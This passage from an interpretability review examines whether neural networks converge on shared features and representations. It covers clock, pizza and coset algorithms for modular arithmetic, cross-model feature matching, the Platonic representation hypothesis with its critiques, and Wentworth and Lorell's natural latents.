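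The trained network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, it gives the number a the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

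which is largest when c is the correct sum.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 is at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. That is the point at 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The answer 1 scores 1.00, only slightly more than its neighbour 2, which scores 0.87.

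Adding a second frequency widens the gap between the correct answer's score and the wrong answers' scores. With k = 5, neighbouring hours are 150 degrees apart, so the wrong answer 2 scores −0.87, which cancels its score at the first frequency. The correct answer now totals 2, and no wrong answer totals more than 1.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in its outputs. Deleting these frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it.

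### From addition to shuffles

Addition modulo 113 is a group, which is a set of operations where doing two in a row always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another group. Chughtai and colleagues used representations to extend the clock to groups in general. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and each clock frequency is one representation.

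In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. For the correct answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. A rotation by an angle θ has trace 2 cos θ, so for addition the trace is twice the clock's score.

Chughtai and colleagues found evidence of this algorithm in networks of two designs trained on seven groups, but the networks did not all use the same representations. Among 50 networks that learned the five-card shuffles and differed only in their random start, most used two representations, typically the same two, but others used different ones or more than two. The researchers had expected networks to tend to learn the simplest representations, but often they did not. These results refute the strong form under the conditions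 most favourable to it. They are consistent with the weak form, since every network's features came from the same short list of possibilities.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the card-shuffling experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They found that almost every neuron sorted the shuffles into cosets. A coset is the set of operations obtained by combining every member of a smaller group with one fixed operation. For example, the 24 shuffles that move the card in slot 5 to slot 1 form a coset.

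One neuron in their account checks whether two shuffles together move a card from slot 5 to slot 1. The first shuffle adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's input if it moves the card from slot 5 to slot 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The second adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 if it fills slot 1 from slot 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The total is zero exactly when the second shuffle fills slot 1 from the slot where the first put the card, which means the card gets to slot 1. A positive total makes the neuron fire, which means the card ends up elsewhere. The ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect those. Knowing whether a card moves from one slot to another, for all 25 pairs of slots, identifies the combined shuffle.

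The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Any function that depends only on where one card goes can be built from a constant and the representation that Chughtai and colleagues call "standard". A neuron that sorts shuffles into cosets by where one card goes will therefore also look like a neuron that uses the standard representation. The accounts differ on whether the ReLU layer multiplies matrices or checks coset membership. Researchers can hardly be sure whether two large networks do the same thing when they can disagree about what one small network does.

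### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that even networks that represent numbers as points on circles can add them by different methods. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the clock method, which requires multiplying the inputs together. Attention can do this multiplication, but a second version had constant attention and learned to average the two points on the circle instead.

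On the 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 and 0 + 1 both equal 1. The midpoint between the two points is (0.25, 0.07) for the first pair and (0.93, 0.25) for the second. Both midpoints lie on a line through the centre at 15 degrees, and so do the midpoints of other pairs that add up to 1. The network only has to find the line closest to a midpoint, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The pizza's scores therefore contain an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks to zero for opposite numbers. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle, the formula with this factor explained 99% of the variance in its outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Accuracy rose from 33% with one circle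 to 91% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

Small changes to the network's width or the strength of its attention switched it abruptly between the two methods. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel. A few used neither method and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

### One algorithm at a higher level

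By 2023 the weak form looked doubtful too, at least if the shared family was meant to be the clock. But in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that the clock, pizza and coset circuits are all versions of one procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

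When a network adds numbers modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds identically to numbers that are six apart, because six steps of 11 make one full turn. Its activation therefore depends only on the remainder after division by 6, and the numbers that share a remainder form a coset. Modulo 67, six steps fall just short of a full turn, so numbers six apart get similar but not identical activations. McCracken and colleagues call a set of such numbers an approximate coset. Each neuron narrows the answer down to one set, and neurons with different frequencies together narrow it further until one answer stands out.

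They had first expected networks to use exact cosets whenever the modulus had suitable factors. The networks often used only one such frequency, alongside others that did not fit, and the researchers loosened the definition in response. The new version still makes a checkable prediction. With m frequencies chosen at random, the correct answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, if

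m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

where n is the modulus and ρ is now a probability. For n = 113, a margin of 10% and a probability of 90%, six frequencies are enough. For a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough. McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs on a wide range of moduli, and the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of n.

The formula gives a sufficient number of frequencies, though, and doesn't predict how many a network will learn. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable input encoding learn every available frequency, which means 56 for n = 113. Adding another layer or a trainable encoding reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

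Whether these networks "do the same thing" depends on what one compares:

| What one compares | Do networks that add numbers agree? |
|---|---|
| The frequencies they use | No, these vary with the random start |
| How they combine the two inputs | No, clocks multiply and pizzas average |
| How they arrange the numbers | Usually in circles, with some exceptions |
| What first-layer neurons respond to | Yes, approximate cosets, according to McCracken and colleagues |
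| The answers | Yes, if they have learned the task |

Agreement in the last row is trivial, so a more abstract description is progress only if it still rules something out. A network whose neurons responded to scattered, unrelated sums would contradict the approximate-coset description, and so would a deep network whose number of frequencies grew in proportion to n. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks will use approximate cosets for every group. The evidence so far comes from the two extremes, modular addition and shuffles, and the conjecture has not been tested on the groups in between.

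Later work supports the search for a better level of description. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks have equivalent geometry, which would remove the best-known counterexample to universality. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examined modular multiplication, where networks had seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies. The mixture disappeared when the analysis listed the numbers as successive powers of one number, which showed that the networks had turned multiplication into addition on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then they repeat. Multiplying the third power, 6, by the fourth, 4, gives the seventh, which is 3 again. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that image-generating diffusion models also learn periodic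 features for modular addition.

### Counting matches in language models

Nobody can analyze a large language model this thoroughly, so researchers count matches between models instead. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starts and found that only 1–5% of neurons were universal. The review suggests that polysemantic neurons may have hidden some shared features. This explanation is weaker if most neurons have one main function, as the neuron studies of late 2026 suggest. But two networks can also divide the same subject differently, as Cammarata's smaller and larger image classifiers did with cars, so that their neurons don't match even though both networks represent the subject. The low count is therefore strong evidence against shared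 neurons but weaker evidence against shared features.

Sparse autoencoders might get around this, and studies cited in the same review found very similar autoencoder features in models of different designs and sizes. But when Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, Llama 3 8B, from different random starts, only about 30% of the directions recurred. Since the model was identical each time, the variation came from the autoencoders. Two models with exactly the same features could therefore appear to share only some of them.

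The evidence for universality is stronger for circuits than for neurons. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) extended universality to circuits in language models. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once, a later "Ada" makes "Lovelace" more likely. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the components behind a given ability appear at a similar point in each model's training.

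Recent comparisons of larger models have given mixed results. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* covers models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It found that the circuit for comparing two numbers was much the same throughout the Qwen family, with a few attention heads writing the relevant signal. In other families, the information appeared earlier and was spread over many components. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) traces a similar difference to the design of attention. Circuits concentrate in one or two heads when groups of heads share some of their parameters, but spread over tens or hundreds when every head has its own.

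Defenders of the strong form can fairly reply that it covers only networks trained in similar ways. But if a change in attention design is enough to make two models dissimilar, the strong form cannot provide the periodic table of features that made it attractive.

The most favourable recent result comes from image models. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* trained a tool on pairs of large vision models to find features that both use. A few hundred shared features reproduced 89–98% of the classification accuracy of the full circuits in both models. Because the tool was trained to find shared features, this shows that a common description exists but not that researchers would find it by studying each model alone.

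### High-low frequency detectors in mice

Olah and colleagues proposed the high-low frequency detector, which responds to fine detail next to coarse detail, as a feature that brains might share. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of them in one layer of InceptionV1, and similar ones in three other classifiers at nearly the same relative depth, 29–33% of the way through. In each network where the researchers examined the weights, the detectors combine earlier neurons that detect fine patterns on one side with earlier neurons that detect coarse patterns on the other.

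In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported something similar in mice. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of cells in the primary visual cortex, and trained an artificial network to predict each cell's responses. They used this network to design sets of very different images that should all excite the same cell, and showed them to the same mice.

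Many cells had a receptive field with two parts. One part responded to a fixed pattern, and the other responded to a texture even when it shifted. In about 77% of cells, the part that tolerated shifts preferred finer detail than the other part, and in about 5% the reverse was true. Ding and colleagues write that this arrangement closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks.

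Olah and colleagues named the candidate detector in 2020, before Ding, Tran and colleagues presented early results in *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2022), so the order of events fits a prediction. The 2022 title refers to tolerance of shifts, not to frequency. Ding, Tran and colleagues therefore do not seem to have been looking for the detector, which makes wishful interpretation less likely.

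The usual summary, that mice have high-low frequency detectors, overstates the match. Recordings from living mice confirmed the two-part structure, but the tests with boundaries between fine and coarse patterns used only the artificial network that imitated the cells. That network is the same general type as the image classifiers where researchers first found the detectors, so it might respond in some of the same ways. In those tests, 39% of the modeled cells preferred boundaries where only the frequency changed, 22% preferred a change in orientation alone, and 38% preferred both. Many of the cells therefore look like general detectors of texture boundaries.

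I count this as a risky prediction that has been partly confirmed. A direct test would repeat the 2021 experiment in mice, showing them images with fine stripes on one side and coarse stripes on the other, while rotating the boundary and varying the difference in frequency. The cells should respond strongly at one orientation and much less when the two sides swap places. Even a clear success would concern early vision, where researchers already knew that brains and networks share edge detectors. Simon and colleagues note that how closely artificial and biological networks correspond remains controversial.

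### How the two forms score

| Mark | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Passed | Partly passed |
| Quantitative predictions | Failed | Partly passed |
| Risky tests passed | Failed | Partly passed |
| Confirmation of the mechanism | Failed | Partly passed |

The strong form implies that nearly all features recur when only the random starting weights change. The shuffling networks contradict this most clearly, because researchers could list the possible features and check which ones each network had learned. The GPT-2 count also points against it, but I give it less weight because it is a count of neurons rather than features. The clock and pizza algorithms are evidence against shared circuits, although they come from slightly different network designs.

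The weak form can be stated in one sentence, but researchers have to specify the shared family for each kind of task. It does better on this point than the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, because one description may cover a whole class of tasks, as approximate cosets do for at least two very different groups. Its quantitative success, the logarithmic growth in frequencies, comes from small networks. It gets partial credit for mechanism because the weights of several image classifiers contain the same construction for high-low frequency detectors, and because interventions confirmed the clock algorithm. For language models, nobody has yet specified a family of circuits precisely enough to predict which member a new model will use.

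## Convergence of whole representations across models

Matching features between models depends on tools such as sparse autoencoders, which find partly different features in each training run. Comparing how two models arrange a whole set of inputs avoids this problem because it needs no list of features. If one model gives similar activation vectors to texts about dogs and wolves, and very different ones to texts about dogs and tax law, another model may do the same. The comparison works even when the two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

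### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", whatever their design and whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. The shadows here are the images and text in the training data, and larger models supposedly recover more of the reality behind them. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because few representations suit many tasks at once, and larger models are more likely to find a good one and more strongly biased towards simple solutions.

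They gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to image models and the pictures' captions to language models. They then calculated the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Here is an invented example with five captioned pictures, listing the nearest neighbour first:

| Item | Image model's nearest two | Language model's nearest two | Share in common, k = 1 | Share in common, k = 2 |
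|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | wolf, cat | sled, wolf | 0 | 1/2 |
| Wolf | husky, cat | husky, cat | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | husky, wolf | husky, wolf | 1 | 1 |
| Sled | truck, husky | husky, truck | 0 | 1 |
| Truck | sled, husky | sled, husky | 1 | 1 |

The score is 3/5, or 0.6, for k = 1 and 4.5/5, or 0.9, for k = 2. With n items, the expected score for unrelated models is k/(n − 1), which is 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2. At k = 4, every item is a neighbour of every other, so the score is always 1. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing k and n.

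Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and took the best-matching pair of layers for each pair of models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Among 78 image models, those that could do more tasks were more alike.

The trend is clear, but the agreement is small. The score reached only 0.16, meaning the two models shared about 1.6 in every 10 neighbours, compared with about 0.1 in 10 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

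### Translating between models without paired examples

A text embedding is a vector that summarizes a whole text, which search systems use to find similar texts. Embeddings from different models are usually incompatible. To translate between them, engineers normally need the same texts embedded by both models.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, vec2vec, that doesn't use such pairs. It starts with a million embeddings from one model and a million from another, made from different texts. One network translates between the two sets through a shared intermediate space, while others are trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. Training also penalizes the translator if translating an embedding into the other model's space and back changes it, or if translation changes the similarities between texts.

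Jha and colleagues tested five text-embedding models built on three different base models. For pairs with different bases, the translated embedding was closer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 others in 82–100% of cases. The correct target's average rank was between 1.02 and 2.88. Without translation, the average rank was about 4,100, no better than chance.

This would be very unlikely if the two geometries were unrelated. A translator can produce realistic-looking embeddings while sending texts about cookery to where the other model puts texts about football. Only a shared arrangement of meanings could favour the correct assignment. When Jha and colleagues removed the penalty for changing similarities, the average rank went back to about 4,200. They selected the best of several training runs, but luck could not explain finding the right text among 8,192 four times out of five.

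Huh and colleagues had also outlined the prediction before vec2vec, when they suggested in 2024 that convergence could allow mappings between domains without paired data. But they were partly explaining earlier successes, since researchers had already translated word vectors between languages this way. Vec2vec is therefore a risky test that the hypothesis passed for text-embedding models, though its success was not a complete surprise.

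The results have limits. Three of the five models share a base, and their embeddings already matched almost perfectly without translation, so those pairs add little evidence. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training texts, translation accuracy between models with different bases ranged from 1% to 60%. For translation to or from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. Accuracy fell to 1% when one of the two models supplied only 10,000 embeddings, but was 81% with 50,000.

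Training was also unreliable. Only three of fifteen test runs between different bases reached 80% accuracy within the allotted time. Jha and colleagues reply that their results are a lower bound, since better training methods should translate more. This is reasonable, as a run may fail because of the training method rather than the geometry. But their version of the hypothesis covers only models trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, so even complete success would not show that images and text lead to the same representation.

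### Broad categories or fine details?

The score for images and text depends heavily on how many items there are to choose from. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for k = 1.

With few pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car, and both models will agree. With millions, the nearest neighbour in the image model can be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased k, the number of neighbours compared, in proportion to the number of items, the score stayed stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organize the details within them differently. Agreement between models of the same kind, such as two image models, did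 not fall as the collection grew.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 items but less than the closest 0.0001% of 15 million, so keeping the number of neighbours (k) fixed means testing for much finer agreement in the larger set. The fall is still a problem, because two identical representations would agree at every scale.

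Huh and colleagues' better defence is that a caption leaves out much of what is in a picture. If captions don't mention a car's pose, the language model cannot group cars by pose. They expect the information that picture and caption share to limit how closely the models agree, and they found that longer, more detailed captions raised the score. But Koepke and colleagues found that neither richer captions nor stronger language models produced agreement on fine details. They also found that scores fell when a picture could have several valid captions, as pictures usually can.

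### Correcting for chance

Other measures use all the similarities, not just the nearest neighbours. The most common is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Researchers make a table of the similarities between every pair of inputs for each model, subtract the averages to get K and L, and calculate

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A value of 1 means that the tables are identical apart from scale. Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They argued that it is too strict because it also counts the similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That may be right, but they chose the neighbour score after seeing that CKA showed little.

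CKA also favours large models, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. Unrelated representations get a positive score that grows with their width relative to the number of inputs. Deeper models provide more pairs of layers, so the best match is higher by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and found the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. The corrected score is

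(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the original score s is below τ. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a τ of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.40 with a τ of 0.30. Their corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.14, so the apparent improvement becomes a decline.

Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. The correlation between the neighbour score and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They describe this as refining the Platonic hypothesis, not refuting it.

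Two later papers dispute how far the refinement should go. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares models by the shortest network of links that joins all the inputs, and reports that agreement on these links also grows with model capacity. On this view, models share global structure, although they agree less on actual distances. But every such network contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by image and language models, so the measure mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1.

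They also found that the correction can remove the CKA trend. The chance level for the best of many layers rises with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses, so the correction can lower larger models' scores even if their layers are converging. For the LLaMA language models, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, the corrected trend kept its original sign. Global convergence is therefore an open question, while the evidence for shared neighbours has survived these corrections. Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument implies agreement on all distances, which is a much stronger claim than shared neighbours can support.

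### How superposition distorts the scores

Similarity scores can also be too low. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, considered two networks that store the same n features in m dimensions, each using its own random directions. They calculated that CKA is then about

m / (m + n)

With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the score is only 0.09, although the networks represent exactly the same features. Two networks that share only some of their features can score higher if they compress their features less.

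This helps defenders of convergence explain low scores, but it also offers another explanation for the trend. Liu and colleagues themselves note that if larger models compress their features less, their scores could rise while the features they share stay the same. Their formula applies to CKA and assumes that the two sets of directions are independent, which may be false for networks trained in similar ways. They did not work out the effect on neighbour scores.

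They recommend comparing the features recovered by sparse autoencoders, which gave higher agreement than comparing raw activations for most of the pairs of image-model layers they tested. However, they trained the autoencoders for each pair jointly so that the two models would share a set of features, so the higher agreement is only weak evidence that the models already had the same features.

### Similar outputs from dissimilar representations

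The identifiability results behind the linear representation hypothesis show that if two models have exactly the same output probabilities, their final representations must match up to a linear map. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same, so learning to give similar answers does not guarantee that good models' representations will converge.

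Their proof starts with a classifier that has one vector for each label and places each input's activation near the vector for its correct label. A second classifier uses the same vectors but swaps which label each one belongs to, and moves the activations to match. Both choose the correct labels. Lengthening the label vectors shrinks the probabilities of wrong labels towards zero, so the two classifiers' outputs become almost identical while their activations remain arranged differently. In a simulation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity of the representations stayed at about 0.001 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

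Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they trained image classifiers with only two dimensions in the final layer. In one classifier, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another, between cars and horses. The two had nearly equal test losses, although their output probabilities differed considerably.

The theorem shows that dissimilar solutions exist, but not that large networks usually find them. Proponents can answer that extra capacity and a bias towards simplicity make training less likely to reach such solutions. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which gives this answer some support. They also proved that representations must be similar when the outputs are close by a stricter measure, one that gives weight to differences in the probabilities of very unlikely labels. Good performance alone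 doesn't guarantee convergence, so proponents need to explain what else in training produces it.

### A direction of change, not a number

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that alignment will grow with scale but doesn't specify how fast, so a score of either 0.2 or 0.6 for the next generation of models would be compatible with it. Even the predicted increase is less certain than it was in 2024, because Koepke and colleagues found that the rise levels off for recent language models.

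Huh and colleagues' theory does contain one quantity that researchers could calculate in advance. In an idealized world where every picture or sentence preserves all the information about an event, certain learners should make the similarity of two observations a and b equal to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If each has a probability of 10% and they occur together with a probability of 2%, twice the 1% expected by chance, the first term is log 2, or 0.69. Huh and colleagues compared arrangements of colours derived from images and from text and found them roughly alike. That is a resemblance between two maps, not a match between predicted and measured similarities. The hypothesis is therefore untested on quantitative predictions. A proper test would count how often things occur together in a collection of images,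 use the formula to predict their similarities, and check the predictions against a model trained only on text.

### Shared world or shared training?

Even complete convergence would not show that the world caused it, because most of these models are transformers and many learned from overlapping collections of internet text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports an average CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Part of the higher figure may come from the width effect that Gröger and colleagues described. Still, training made the models less alike, so a high score between trained models may be due in large part to their common design.

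Architecture alone is a less convincing explanation for the match between images and captions, because the inputs are so different. But people wrote the captions while looking at the pictures, so the models may share human habits of description as well as facts about the world. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in how researchers build AI systems, often designing them to imitate people and preferring designs that suit the available hardware. The test inputs matter too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models alone probably cannot explain the alignment, because a representation depends on both the model and the data it processes. It adds that researchers do not agree on what the representations are converging to.

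*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also argues, on philosophical grounds, that similarity scores cannot settle what a representation is about. Two models might group the same pictures because both represent cows, or because both represent the green fields where cows usually stand. Huh and colleagues could make the weaker claim that models converge on the statistics of their data, which is easier to defend because it doesn't require deciding between cows and fields. But that claim would no longer imply that the models have recovered the reality behind the data.

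An experiment in simulated worlds could separate these explanations. Researchers could train two networks of different designs on the same world, one on camera images and the other on readings from touch sensors, with no human descriptions. They could then train two networks of the same design on camera images from worlds with different objects and physical laws. If the world drives convergence, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests, the first pair should agree more closely on how to group a common set of objects. Closer agreement in the second pair would favour architecture as the explanation.

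## The natural abstraction hypothesis

Convergence between networks would be easier to explain if there were only a few good ways to summarize the world. Any capable learner would then end up with much the same summaries, whatever its design. Wentworth has been developing this idea since 2020, later with David Lorell. Their work so far is mostly mathematical, with few experiments.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

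*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* names the three parts of the hypothesis: abstractability (a short summary of a system holds the information that matters far away from it), convergence (many kinds of learner find the same summaries) and human-compatibility (these summaries match everyday human concepts).

Abstractability could be true without the other two. The world might have many equally good short summaries, so that different learners choose different ones. Or AI systems might all converge on summaries that no person has ever used.

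The main argument for abstractability comes from chaos. Suppose balls bounce around a box without losing energy. An observer who is even slightly unsure of the balls' starting positions soon has no idea where any ball is, because every collision magnifies the error. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. These three numbers are all the observer can still know, and the ideal gas law uses them.

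Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner pointed out in a 2023 critique that learners can converge only if the summaries form a roughly discrete set. For example, a learner could track a rotating gear's speed and temperature separately, or it could track the speed multiplied by the temperature, or by the square of the temperature. If such mixtures were just as useful, two learners would rarely choose the same one.

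As evidence for human-compatibility, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that small children can learn a word from a handful of examples. The children must therefore have worked out most of the likely meanings before hearing the word. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but people also share a type of brain, which could explain the shared concepts. As evidence for agreement between AI systems, Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues' work on convergence.

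The wording makes the hypothesis hard to refute. It covers "a wide variety" of learners, so two networks that learn different versions of a concept don't contradict it.

### The two conditions for a natural latent

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent Λ natural for two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions. The mediation condition is that the parts are independent once Λ is known:

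P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

The redundancy condition is that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Suppose someone secretly chooses red or black, then draws one card of that colour from each of two packs. The colour is a natural latent for the two cards. You can learn it from either card, and once you know it, seeing one card doesn't help you predict the other.

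Most real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The mediation error, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), is the information the parts still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error, H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part.

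Now suppose we flip a coin 2,000 times and split the flips into two halves. The coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The exact bias satisfies mediation perfectly because, once it is known, one half of the flips gives no further information about the other. Each half also gives a good estimate of the bias. If the true value is 0.70, the share of heads in a half will be within 0.03 of it about 95% of the time. But no finite number of flips determines the bias exactly, which is why *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* describes the bias of a die as a natural latent only "to reasonable precision".

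The table gives approximate errors for several summaries of the 2,000 flips. The redundancy column uses whichever half is less informative.

| Summary | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias to the nearest tenth | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Bias to the nearest hundredth | Under 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Whether heads or tails won the first half | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| Whether the first half had an odd number of heads | 3.9 | 1.0 |
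| Complete record of the first half | 0 | About 720 |
| No information at all | 3.9 | 0 |

Wentworth and Lorell calculated the 0.06, and the other figures follow from the same assumptions. The odd-or-even summary is arbitrary and fails both conditions. The halves still share all 3.9 bits once it is known, and knowing the second half barely helps predict it. The winner of the first half meets only the redundancy condition, and the complete record meets only the mediation condition. The rounded bias does reasonably well on both, although finer rounding reduces one error and increases the other.

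Whether the bias meets the redundancy condition also depends on how the flips are divided into parts. A single flip gives little information about the bias, so the bias would fail the condition if each flip were a separate part. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts.

### Why every mediator contains the natural latent

The main theorem is that if X₁ and X₂ are independent given a latent Λ, and another latent Λ′ can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, then Λ determines Λ′.

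This is because Λ′ can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Once Λ is known, the two parts are independent, so the two answers are too. But the answers always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Two separately thrown dice, for example, could match every time only if both always landed on the same face. So once Λ is known, Λ′ has only one possible value.

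If the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell write this limit as ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_red is the larger redundancy error. They proved it with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* contains a shorter algebraic proof. In the coin example, let Λ be the exact bias and Λ′ the winner of the first half. The mediation error is 0 and the larger redundancy error is 0.058, so someone who knows the bias should be uncertain about the winner by at most 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

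Because a natural latent meets both conditions, the theorem implies that every other mediator contains it, which makes it the smallest mediator, and that it contains everything else that can be worked out from either part alone. Two natural latents for the same parts must therefore carry the same information.

### Two agents with the same predictions

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* imagines two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about a series of numbers. Alice thinks the numbers come from rolls of a biased die, while Bob uses a large neural network. If Alice's latent is natural, and Bob's latent also makes the two parts of the data independent, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. In principle, someone could therefore calculate the die's bias from the internals of Bob's network.

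Wentworth and Lorell also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. He can also use X₂, for the same reason. For Alice to be sure of a translation in both cases, her latent must be calculable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

This elegant result falls well short of establishing convergence. Bob's latent may contain much besides the bias, and the theorem does not imply that he represents the bias separately. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a learner with limited capacity for passing information along will tend to keep only the smallest mediator. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, without proof.

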